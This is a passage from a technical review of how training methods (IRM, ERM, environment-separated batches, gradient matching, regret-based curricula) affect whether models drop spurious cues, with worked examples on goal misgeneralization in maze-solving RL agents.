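Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty being symmetric. If a model fails on 10% of multiple-choice questions and 40% of open-ended ones, training can close the gap by lowering the second failure rate or by raising the first. They therefore held the checkable wordings fixed as a reference and applied the penalty only to the others. Consistency on safety requests rose to 84.6%. It was 60.8% on requests built by a different procedure, compared with 13.7% without a penalty and 8.8% with V-REx.

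The experiment did not include a cue with a known agreement rate, and requiring equal error is different from IRM's requirement that the same classifier be best in every environment. It does show that training a model to behave uniformly can achieve this by making the model uniformly worse. The version that worked also relied on knowing which wordings belonged together and which rewards were trustworthy, information that pooled training doesn't use.

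### What a tie with ERM means

Equal scores for ERM and IRM on a benchmark can mean that both dropped the cue, that both kept it, or that the benchmark contains no harmful cue. In DomainBed's reversed Colored MNIST environment, both scored about 10% because both had kept the cue. Lopez-Paz now concedes that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited", and argues that a single label per example provides too little information to identify an invariant mechanism. This is a reason to doubt IRM, but it doesn't support the view that ERM finds invariant features unaided. If IRM often fails to remove varying cues despite explicitly penalising them, we should be more cautious about expecting ERM to remove them without such a penalty.

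The counting result also suggests a risk for curricula. If an agent's training environments contain thousands of cues, a few dozen kinds of task may leave many combinations of those cues that work in every environment. In the linear model, a generator that produces a million levels by adjusting three settings can leave almost as many such combinations as one that produces four well-chosen levels.

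The threshold does not apply exactly to agents, however, because it assumes that the invariant features are noisy, whereas the cheese in the mouse's mazes always marks the reward. In the dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one character argues that if some available predictor makes no errors in any environment, ERM can reach invariance by driving training error to zero, although it would need data from "lots of environments". This argument covers only situations that the training environments include, and networks can also reach zero training error by memorising exceptions. Like ERM, a shifting curriculum has no invariance penalty, so any pressure to drop cues would have to come from changes in its mix of environments.

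## Does meeting environments one after another remove cues that pooling keeps?

Training on environments one at a time can remove a cue that helps on average, even without an invariance penalty. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024) proved this for a simple learning problem in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*. Their theorem is the strongest theoretical support for the invariance argument, because plain gradient descent removes the cue and the training differs from pooled training only in what each batch contains. But the theorem holds only under demanding conditions, and some experiments show that models can learn extra cues when trained on environments separately.

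### The setting and the result

In matrix sensing, a learner estimates a hidden table of numbers from measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of the table's entries. Xu and colleagues build the table from two parts. One part, $A^\star$, is the same in every environment, like an invariant feature. The other, $A^{(e)}$, changes from one environment to the next, like a cue. A measurement $X$ in environment $e$ gives the result

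$$y = \langle X, A^\star\rangle + \langle X, A^{(e)}\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum. The learner writes its estimate as $UU^\top$, starts with very small numbers in $U$ and reduces the squared error by gradient descent.

The cue doesn't average out to zero over the environments, so the best predictor for the pooled data uses it. With large pooled batches, training converges on $A^\star$ plus the average cue. Stopping early doesn't help, because the estimate never comes close to $A^\star$. If each batch instead comes from a single environment chosen at random, and the steps are large, the estimate approaches $A^\star$ alone.

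### Why the cue shrinks

Suppose the invariant feature always has strength 1, while the cue has strength −9 in half of the environments and +11 in the other half, so its average strength is also 1. Because the model multiplies $U$ by itself, a feature's gradient is proportional to how much of that feature the model has already learned. One step of size $\eta$ therefore multiplies the learned cue by about $1+\eta s$, where $s$ is the cue's strength in that batch. This calculation leaves out the saturation terms, which slow a feature's growth as it nears its target, so it describes only the early part of training.

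| Batches | Step size | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (−9, then +11) | 0.05 | × 0.55 | × 1.55 | × 0.85 |
| Pooled (1, then 1) | 0.05 | × 1.05 | × 1.05 | × 1.10 |
| Separate (−9, then +11) | 0.01 | × 0.91 | × 1.11 | × 1.01 |

At a step size of 0.05, separate batches shrink the cue by about 15% every two steps, while pooled batches increase it by 10%, the same rate as the invariant feature. With separate batches, the invariant feature still grows at that rate and becomes a thousand times larger in about 140 steps. By then the cue has shrunk by a factor of about 80,000.

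Multiplying out the two steps shows where the difference comes from:

$$(1+\eta s_1)(1+\eta s_2) = 1 + \eta(s_1+s_2) + \eta^2 s_1 s_2.$$

The middle term depends only on the average strength, so pooling doesn't change it. The last term is negative when the cue points in opposite directions in the two batches. At a step size of 0.05, the middle term is +0.10 and the last is −0.25. At a step size of 0.01, the last term is only a twenty-fifth as large, so the cue grows.

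In the theorem, the environments come in random order, so several +11 batches in a row can make the cue large for a while. The cue shrinks in a typical training run, but its average size over many runs grows by 5% per step because a few runs where it becomes very large dominate the average. Xu and colleagues therefore track a fractional power of the size, which gives rare large values less weight. With a power of 0.1, the average of that quantity falls by about 0.7% per step in this example.

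The effect depends on how the model stores its features. In ordinary linear regression, a training step adds to the cue's weight instead of multiplying it. With the same alternating batches and a step size of 0.05, the weight ends up moving between 0.74 and 1.26, around the pooled answer of 1. Networks with several layers are more like the matrix model, because their updates usually depend on what they have already learned.

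Dropping this cue also raises the error only slightly. A model that ignores it has a mean squared error of 101 from the cue's variation, and a model that uses it at its average strength has an error of 100. Pooled training still keeps the cue because using it lowers the error by 1%.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires the cue's strength to vary a lot compared with its average. The step size must be large enough for that variation to matter, but small enough that a strong cue doesn't grow out of control. The invariant feature and the cue must lie in nearly separate directions, and the cue's own components must hardly interact. Each batch must contain enough measurements to keep sampling error low. Training must also stop after a limited number of steps, which depends on the step size and on how small the starting values were.

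Taken literally, these conditions are extreme. Let $M_1$ be an upper limit on the cue's strength, and let $M_2$ be a lower limit on its variance divided by one plus the size of its average. The proof covers step sizes between $24/M_2$ and $1/(64M_1)$, so it applies only if $M_2$ is more than 1,536 times $M_1$. A cue that averages 1 and varies equally far above and below that average would have to vary by about 3,000 times the strength of the invariant feature.

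The simulations suggest that these constants are far stricter than necessary. Xu and colleagues used a step size of 0.05 and gave the cue a strength of $1-M$ or $1+M$ at random. The model learned both features when $M$ was small and began to exclude the cue at around $M=5$. The two-step calculation gives a threshold of 6.4. Limited training time may explain the gap. At $M=5$ the cue still grows, but only by about 2% per step, so it is still tiny when the model has learned the invariant feature. When Xu and colleagues varied the step size instead, the cue disappeared at 0.05 and above.

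They also extend the theorem to a two-layer network whose units square their inputs. That version uses a modified training algorithm and requires the combined size of the signals in the current environment, which a real learner would have to estimate.

### Reversed environments are still necessary

By the same arithmetic, the colour cue in Colored MNIST survives separate batches. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so its strength, measured as agreement minus disagreement, is 0.8 and 0.6. Both multipliers are therefore above 1 at any step size, and reliance on colour grows whatever the order of the batches. IRM can use the difference between 80% and 90%, but separate batches can remove a cue only if it disagrees with the label more often than it agrees in at least one environment.

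Environments where the cue is reversed must also be fairly common for training to remove it. Pooled training stops favouring the cue with strengths −9 and +11 when 55% of the data come from the −9 environments. With separate batches and a step size of 0.05, the required share is modestly lower, at about 42%.

The mouse's mazes are much less balanced, with the cheese outside the corner in only 5% of them. Suppose each ordinary batch multiplies a cue by 1.05 and 5% of batches come from reversed environments. Each reversed batch would then have to cut the cue to less than 40% of its size to stop it growing overall. That change is about 12 times as large as the one an ordinary batch makes.

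### Gradients that agree across environments

The term $s_1s_2$ is a special case of a more general effect. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, looked at what happens when training takes one small step in each of two environments. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gradients of the error in those environments, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\alpha$ the step size. Averaged over the two possible orders, the weights after both steps are approximately

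$$\theta - \alpha(G_1+G_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(G_1\cdot G_2).$$

The first two terms amount to pooled training. The third moves the weights to values where the two gradients point in more similar directions, so a step that reduces the error in one environment also reduces it in the other. For the cue with strengths −9 and +11, this third term is the −0.25 that made it shrink.

Shi and colleagues turned this into a training method called Fish. It copies the model, trains the copy for one step in each environment, and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy. Moving the original all the way would be ordinary training with each batch drawn from a single environment, so Fish is a close test of whether such batches matter in deep networks.

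In CdSprites, the clearest test from Shi and colleagues, a network must tell squares from ovals. Each training environment has its own two colours, one for squares and one for ovals, so colour always indicates shape in training, but it doesn't in the test images. With ten training environments, Fish scored 100% and ERM scored 50%, which is chance. Fish also scored 50% when its batches mixed the environments. The table shows the same comparison on natural images, in percent. The FMoW figures are for land use in satellite images, in the region where each model did worst.

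| Data set | Fish | Fish with mixed batches | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CdSprites, 10 environments | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FMoW | 34.3 | 33.4 | 31.7 |
| VLCS | 77.6 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Office-Home | 68.6 | 66.5 | 66.5 |

CdSprites differs from Xu and colleagues' setting because no colour reverses during training. Each colour helps in one environment and is missing from the others, while shape helps in all of them. Shape also predicts perfectly, so a small push towards shared features may be enough for the network to learn shape before it memorises the colours. ERM also learned shape when there were enough environments. Its accuracy stayed near chance with up to 20 environments but reached 95% with 40 or more, presumably because memorising 80 colours is harder than recognising two shapes. The invariance argument therefore holds for pooled training here, but only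 with many environments.

Separate batches made little difference on the natural images. Across all of DomainBed, Fish averaged 67.1% and ERM 67.0%. On Colored MNIST, Fish scored 51.6% and ERM 52.0%. We should expect no gain in the hardest part of the Colored MNIST test, because it holds out the only reversed environment.

Fish did better than ERM on CivilComments, where a model can wrongly treat the mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. Its accuracy on the worst group was 72.8%, compared with 58.1% for ERM in the same study. But it did worse than ERM on wildlife photographs from 324 camera locations, and Shi and colleagues say it struggles to beat ERM when there are many environments.

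*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes several other methods that align gradients more directly. AND-mask deletes any part of an environment's gradient whose sign differs from that in most other environments. If gradients from 98 environments strengthen the model's reliance on a cue and gradients from two weaken it, this rule would keep the cue and discard the two environments' opposing gradients. Fishr penalises differences between environments in how much the gradients of individual examples vary.

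The IGA method penalises differences between the environments' average gradients. Shi and colleagues point out that these differences vanish if the ERM solution is already the best in every training environment, so IGA then behaves just like ERM. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) adds that IGA can miss the invariant predictor when the amount of noise differs between environments.

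### When separate environments add cues

Separating environments can also hide the examples that contradict a cue. This is a common problem in continual learning, where a model trains on a sequence of tasks and usually loses access to earlier data. If the first task contains only red cars and white bikes, colour is enough to tell them apart. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, calls colour in this example a *local spurious feature*, because it predicts the label within one task but not over the whole sequence.

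To show that such features do harm even when a model forgets nothing, Lesort split each of four image collections into five tasks with different classes. A pretrained network with fixed weights supplied the features, and a linear classifier learned to separate the classes within each task. After each task, Lesort froze the part of the classifier that handled that task's classes. The finished classifier did well when choosing among the classes of a single task, but much worse when choosing among the classes of all five.

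Choosing among more classes is harder, so Lesort ran the same comparison with a method that assigns each picture to the class with the nearest average features, without selecting among features. That method's accuracy dropped much less. Correcting for differences in scale between the parts of the classifier didn't remove the gap. The most likely explanation is that the classifier had relied on features that separate the classes within a task but not across tasks.

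In another experiment, Lesort trained networks to separate means of transport from other things in CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of ten tasks marked the two classes with small squares in two randomly chosen colours, while the test pictures had no squares. When every training picture had a square, a network trained on one task classified marked pictures almost perfectly but was close to chance on unmarked ones. Over the ten tasks, every method averaged below 70% on unmarked pictures, compared with 96.7% for a network that trained without squares. Some networks reached a good solution during training and later lost it.

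The changing colours were therefore not enough to make the networks ignore the squares. Results improved when 75% or fewer of the training pictures had a square. In those cases, training on one task after another did better than IRM and similar methods, probably because some pictures in every task could only be classified by their content. This experiment doesn't test Xu and colleagues' mechanism, since the colours changed at random and no fixed cue switched direction between tasks.

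### Block length, forgetting and replay

A major difference between these two lines of work is how long training stays in one environment. Xu and colleagues draw a new environment at every step, while continual learning usually trains on each task until the model masters it.

The cue with strengths −9 and +11 also shows the effect of longer blocks, once saturation is included. Suppose the learned cue starts at a size of 0.001, as in the simulations. After 20 consecutive steps in the +11 environment, the model uses the cue at a strength of 10.8, almost its full value there, while the invariant feature has barely started to grow. The first step in the −9 environment then removes nearly all of the cue. With blocks this long, the model's reliance on the cue depends mostly on which environment it was trained on last.

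How long a correction lasts depends on forgetting. In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) trained a network on one image task and then on unrelated tasks, returning to the first task every five tasks. Accuracy on the first task collapsed between visits. But after one extra pass through that task's data, the network recovered much of its accuracy, and it recovered more on later visits. It had kept useful knowledge that its accuracy before the extra pass didn't reflect. If the same is true of cues, a network that seems to have dropped one could relearn it quickly.

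They also trained networks on sequences of up to 1,000 tasks with recurring classes. Overall accuracy rose over time, and faster when classes returned more often. Classes that returned more than once every ten tasks reached over half the accuracy of ordinary shuffled training. More training on each task helped up to a point, after which the network forgot more than it learned. The correct label for a given picture never changed, so these results show how well a network retains a correction, but not whether alternating environments cancel a cue.

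Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later batches, can bring back the missing counterexamples. A stored picture of a white car shows that white doesn't always mean bike. Lesort considers replay an excellent remedy for local spurious features because it imitates random sampling from all the tasks so far. That also makes training more like pooling. Replay can correct the model's reliance on a cue that is useless over the whole sequence, but using a cue that helps on average will still lower the error, as it does in pooling.

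Some methods prevent forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Lesort argues that these penalties can make a model keep cues, because the weights that rely on them will look important. Dropping a cue may require letting the error on old tasks rise for a while, which these methods try to avoid.

More recent work on continual learning has mostly examined other parts of the problem. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) cites evidence that cues carry over from one task to the next and often become stronger, and notes that the usual scores don't show whether a model succeeded by using robust features or cues. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) raises the same problem with standard tests and adds tests in which the cue is skin tone or artificial noise. *Provable Effects of Data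 Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses tasks whose main features resemble each other, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles. Its model assumes that these features are positively correlated, so it doesn't cover a cue that reverses.

### Does large-model training meet the conditions?

Developers of large language models usually shuffle data from many sources into large batches, which removes most of the variation that the theorem relies on. If each batch is a random mixture of examples with cue strengths of −9 and +11, the average strength in a batch of 1,000 will usually be between about 0.4 and 1.6, so almost every step strengthens the cue. In the simplified calculation with a step size of 0.05, the cue shrinks if batches contain one or two examples but grows if they contain three.

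Very small mixed batches are not a practical fix either. When Xu and colleagues simulated pooled training with small batches, the estimate was unstable and did not approach either the invariant or the pooled solution.

Momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the current one, may weaken the effect even when each environment has its own batches. Lesort and colleagues note that momentum mixes gradients from the previous task with those from the current one. If environments change at every step, this amounts to partial pooling. Adam also uses momentum, and because it sets a separate step size for each parameter, the simple multipliers no longer apply directly.

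The step size needed to shrink a cue depends on the cue. With strengths of −9 and +11, step sizes between about 0.02 and 0.15 shrink it, while a cue whose strength varies less needs larger steps. Many training schedules reduce the learning rate towards the end. If it falls to 0.01 in this example, a small remaining cue would start to grow again and become a thousand times larger in about 1,400 steps.

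Large steps can also reduce reliance on cues in a different way that works with mixed batches. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports this benefit for several types of image network, including a pretrained transformer. It explains that large steps quickly make a network confident in its predictions. A network that relies on a cue is then confidently wrong on examples where the cue fails, and these examples come to dominate the loss.

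For example, suppose a network choosing between two classes always follows the cue, and 2.5% of examples contradict it. Those examples account for about 10% of the total loss if the network's score for its answer is 1, and 95% if the score is 5. In the experiments, test accuracy was closely related to the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training. The intended feature predicted the label perfectly in these data, so the network could classify the exceptions correctly by learning it. Large steps would not have the same benefit if the cue added information that the intended feature lacked.

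Some kinds of training do keep environments apart. In federated learning, for example, each hospital or phone trains on its own data before a server combines the results. Xu and colleagues suggest that their theorem may help explain what such systems learn. Developers may also train a model in stages, with one type of task in each stage. But a stage can last thousands of steps, which is closer to continual learning than to switching environments at every step. A curriculum that chooses levels by regret could switch sooner, because it responds to the agent's failures.

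## Do reinforcement-learning agents trained on varied levels lose their proxy goals?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training on a fixed mixture of levels with curricula that choose levels according to the agent's failures, both in theory and in three simulated games. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, agents trained on a fixed mixture tended to keep heading for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in roughly one maze out of ten. The curricula could correct this when such mazes were far rarer, but they failed when their estimates of where the agent was failing were wrong.

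### Levels that tell two goals apart

A *proxy goal*, such as the mouse's corner rule, calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels but not in all possible ones. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new levels but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's return on the true goal (its total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less). In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a true return more than a fixed amount $C$ below the maximum.

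A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the same path is the shortest route to both. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can run to the corner and stay there without eating. But if walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns zero reward, so the mouse has no reason to change its behaviour. A reversed environment therefore helps correct an agent only if the agent could have done better there.

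### Average return and worst-case regret

In both theorems, $\varepsilon$ is how far the trained policy's return may fall below the best possible return, and $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels in training. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem concerns agents that maximise average return over a fixed mixture. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. If a share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are distinguishing, that policy's true return in deployment is more than $\beta C$ below the best achievable.

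The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 maze out of 100, a corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could therefore produce this mouse, even though it might earn almost no reward in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

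The second theorem uses *regret*, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best return achievable in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the expected return. *Minimax regret* training aims to minimize a policy's largest regret over all levels. Any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a true return within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mixture of the available levels.

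The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can take the best route in each one and have zero regret everywhere. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, however rare the level was in the original mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every mixture is an approximate minimax-regret policy.

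The corner-seeker's average regret is at most 0.01, but its regret in the hundredth maze is close to 1. A *regret-based designer* is a program that selects levels where the agent's regret is highest. It would keep selecting mazes like the hundredth until the mouse went to the cheese. If the mouse then started avoiding corners, its regret would be highest in the ordinary mazes, and the designer would switch back to those.

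Choosing the levels with the lowest return doesn't work, because the lowest returns come from impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the stored mazes for most training mixtures, compared with 18% of newly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret, so selecting for high regret doesn't favor it, provided regret is measured correctly.

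### Three games

The experiments used mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, which can be anywhere in the maze. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, which give the reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects keys for their own sake wastes time.

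Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods:

- Domain randomization draws new levels from a fixed mixture.
- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from the same mixture, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent only on stored levels.
- ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, it could move walls or the mouse's starting point, but it couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

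PLR and ACCEL each ran with two measures of regret. The practical measure is the best return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average return there. The exact measure uses a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return.

The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. The table shows the approximate minimum share needed for the agents to pursue the true goal in distinguishing levels.

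| Game | Domain randomization | PLR and ACCEL, estimated regret | ACCEL, exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% | 1% or less | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | Mostly below 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | 10% | ACCEL did worse than domain randomization | 0.001% |

When agents scored low in distinguishing levels, it was mainly because they pursued the wrong goal. In the two cheese games, every agent did well in ordinary levels, and agents that missed the cheese in distinguishing levels usually reached the corner or the dish instead.

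Lack of exposure doesn't explain the results for domain randomization either. With 200 million training steps and a new level about every 128 steps, a mouse in the corner game would see about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of the mazes came from the distinguishing generator, which would be about 16,000, the mouse still learned to go to the corner.

More training helped a little. In the dish game, agents trained by domain randomization with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, the agents were still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based agents were after 200 million.

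The thresholds also depend on how prominent the proxy is. In the main dish experiments, the mouse's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the dish was shown only once, all methods were somewhat robust, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Repeating the dish made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that seek the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This matches the supervised experiments in which a stronger cue has an early advantage in training. The 1% and 10% figures are therefore specific to these games, and in CoinRun 2% was enough.

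### What the agent never tries

Unlike a classifier, an agent gets feedback only on the actions it tries. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, point out that an agent's data change as its policy changes, even when domain randomization keeps the mixture of levels fixed. Domain randomization differs in this respect from pooled training on a fixed data set.

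A simplified calculation shows how much this can slow correction. Suppose that when the cheese is away from the corner, the mouse goes to the cheese with probability $p$ and otherwise goes to the corner, where it gets nothing. Training adjusts the log-odds of going to the cheese. If a teacher labelled "cheese" as the right choice, as in supervised learning with log loss, the average push on the log-odds would be $1-p$. If the mouse learns only from reward, the push is

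$$p(1-p).$$

When $p$ is 1%, the push from labels is 0.99 and the push from reward is 0.0099. Raising $p$ from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as many small steps with reward as with labels, and starting from 0.1% takes about 130 times as many. Practical algorithms rescale their updates, so the ratios will differ, but reward still gives no push when $p$ is zero.

The mouse keeps earning reward for going to the corner in the ordinary mazes. Developers often add a small bonus for varied behaviour, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. This bonus makes $p$ less likely to fall to zero.

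Exploration can't be the only obstacle, however. Reaching the dish ends the episode, while a mouse that reaches an empty corner can keep exploring until its 128 steps run out. A mouse that seeks the dish therefore has fewer chances to find the true goal, yet domain randomization corrected dish-seeking with a smaller share of distinguishing levels than corner-seeking required. This may be because a fixed corner is easier to learn than a dish that moves from maze to maze.

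### When the curriculum misjudges regret

Limited exploration can harm the curriculum as well as the agent. Computing exact regret requires knowing the best policy for each level, so practical methods estimate regret from what the agent has achieved. If a mouse has reached the cheese once in a maze and now succeeds 10% of the time, its estimated regret is about 0.9. If it has never reached the cheese there, its estimated regret is zero, the same as in a maze it has mastered.

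This problem probably explains the failure in keys and chests. A mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimates understate what it could achieve. With estimated regret, neither PLR nor ACCEL increased the share of distinguishing levels in that game. ACCEL did even worse than PLR, apparently because its greater freedom let it generate more levels that the estimates wrongly favoured.

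Even with good regret estimates, a method can't select distinguishing levels that never appear. PLR can replay such a level only after drawing it from the mixture, and every regret-based method became less reliable as these levels became rarer. ACCEL was less affected because it could copy the few it found. In a separate test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese and change the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels.

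In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) had already questioned the estimates that these methods commonly use. In a robot-navigation game, they compared regret scores with how often an agent solved each of 2,500 levels. The scores tended to rise with the success rate, so the curriculum spent much of its time on levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect this happened because the agent predicted its own return poorly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided that source of error by using measured returns instead of predictions, but their method still requires the agent to have succeeded at least once.

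Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by *learnability*, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This is the same expression as the push in the two-choice example. Learnability is highest for levels the agent solves half the time and zero for levels it always or never solves. By default, their method tests 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 most learnable, and draws half of each training batch from those.

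If 1% of levels were distinguishing, the 5,000 would include about 50 of them. If the mouse sometimes solved those 50 and had mastered all the others, the method would keep all 50, and their share of the training batches would rise from 1% to 3%. If the mouse never solved them, they would score no higher than the mastered levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues published their study in 2025, nobody had tested whether selecting levels by learnability reduces goal misgeneralization.

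Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) improved the regret estimates in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They used mazes with a key and a locked door. In most, the agent can ignore both and walk to the target, but in a few the door blocks the way. PLR performed very poorly in tests that required the key with either of two standard regret estimates, and selection by learnability also performed poorly.

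The new estimate uses points in an episode where the agent predicted a high return but then got a lower one. PLR did much better with this estimate. A program that built each maze as the agent explored it did better still, especially in larger mazes, though training took about four times as long. To avoid rewarding impossible levels, the estimate gives zero to any level the agent has never solved, so it could still miss a maze where a corner-seeking agent never finds the cheese. These experiments tested whether agents learned a rarely needed skill. That problem is close to the problem of proxy goals, but the experiments didn't measure which goal an agent pursues.

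An agent can also lose the ability to learn from the levels it gets. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained agents for two billion steps on simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, PLR kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved, while the agent's weights grew and its internal features became less varied. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the agent learned to predict returns improved performance without changing the rule for choosing levels. If the same happens with proxy goals, the mouse might still go to the corner even if the curriculum chose the right mazes.

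### What the guarantee assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that developers know the proxy in advance, but they do assume that the agent can train on levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy once the method has found them. If a simulator can place cheese only in corners, no rule for choosing levels will meet this condition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves the point more generally: an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may learn the wrong one.

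The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those levels. Suppose a programmer checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese by testing whether the mouse is in the top-left corner. The check works in every ordinary maze, but it rewards the proxy in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A regret-based curriculum would then count going to the cheese as a failure and train the mouse to go to the corner. Such mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed in rare levels.

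The simple form of the second theorem also assumes the agent can see which level it is in. Imagine two mazes that look identical to the mouse, with cheese on the left in one and on the right in the other, and only enough time to try one side. The mouse can do no better than guess, which gives it a regret of 0.5 in each maze. A designer that looks for the highest regret could keep choosing these two mazes and ignore others where going to the corner gives a regret of 0.3.

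*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes this kind of stagnation and proposes a refined objective to address it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by adding to its bound the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst training levels and in deployment. If those regrets are 0.5 and 0, the agent is guaranteed to fall short by at most $0.5+\varepsilon$.

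### Goals from earlier stages

A regret-based curriculum can return to old levels when the agent starts failing in them. Many training programmes instead finish one task and move on to another. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents trained on two successive targets often remained attracted to features of the first, even after three million steps of training on the second, which never rewarded those features.

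They explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training raises the values of the target's colour and shape until they add up to a fixed total. Suppose that total is 1, all values start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross then has a value of 0.5, so training on it adds 0.25 each to red and cross. Red ends at 0.75, diamond stays at 0.5 and cross reaches only 0.25, although the cross was part of the latest target. The agents showed the same pattern, with stronger preferences for repeated features and weaker ones for new features that appeared alongside them.

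The second stage of this example doesn't lower the value of diamonds, because its mazes contain none. In Brown and Young's equations, training lowers that value when a diamond appears in the same maze as the new target and the agent sometimes goes to the diamond instead. Such a maze is a distinguishing level for the old goal. Changing the task is therefore not enough to remove an earlier goal if pursuing that goal never reduces reward in the new levels.

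Across all the agents, a model based only on the last training stage predicted their preferences much worse than one based on their full training history. A model that included both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full one, so what the agents had trained on mattered more than the order. The study covers one type of network, with at most two stages and a single training run for each sequence of tasks, so it can't show whether a longer curriculum would eventually remove the old preferences.

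## Does a cue that stops driving behaviour disappear from the model?

A cue that stops driving behaviour often stays in the model. A model can stop making errors with a cue by learning where the cue works, and it can go on encoding a cue that it no longer uses. Premise 3 of the invariance argument is that correction removes a cue instead of adding an exception. The averaging rule supports this premise for a cue that is right half the time overall, but only if the predictor can't tell the environments apart.

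### When the model can recognise its environment

Suppose there are two equally large environments, one ordinary and one reversed. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in the ordinary environment and 10% in the reversed one, while shape agrees with it in 75% of images in both. A predictor that sees only shape and colour gives colour no weight, so it is right 75% of the time.

Now give every image from the ordinary environment a white border and every image from the reversed one a black border. Let $Z$ be +1 for white and −1 for black. The best predictor's log-odds become

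$$X_s\ln 3 + Z\,X_c\ln 9.$$

Shape keeps its weight of 1.10. Colour gets a weight of 2.20, and the border determines its sign. The predictor now follows colour inside a white border and predicts the opposite inside a black one, which makes it right 90% of the time in both environments. Its average log loss falls from 0.562 to 0.277. Training that minimises average error therefore favours a model that keeps the cue and uses it conditionally.

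The border and the colour together predict the label equally well in every training environment, although neither predicts it by itself over the whole pool. The combination therefore meets the definition of an invariant feature. Premise 4, that only constant features remain, can be true even though the model still relies on colour.

The conditional cue can help even when the model recognises environments unreliably. If the model identifies the environment correctly with probability $r$, and its mistakes are unrelated to the image's shape and colour, the cue agrees with the label with probability $0.1+0.8r$. At 60% recognition, the cue agrees with the label 58% of the time, which is enough to give it a weight of 0.32. Above about 81% recognition, the cue overrides shape whenever they conflict.

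The harm appears in new environments. If images with white borders start to come from an environment where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, this predictor is right 10% of the time, while a predictor that uses only shape is still right 75% of the time.

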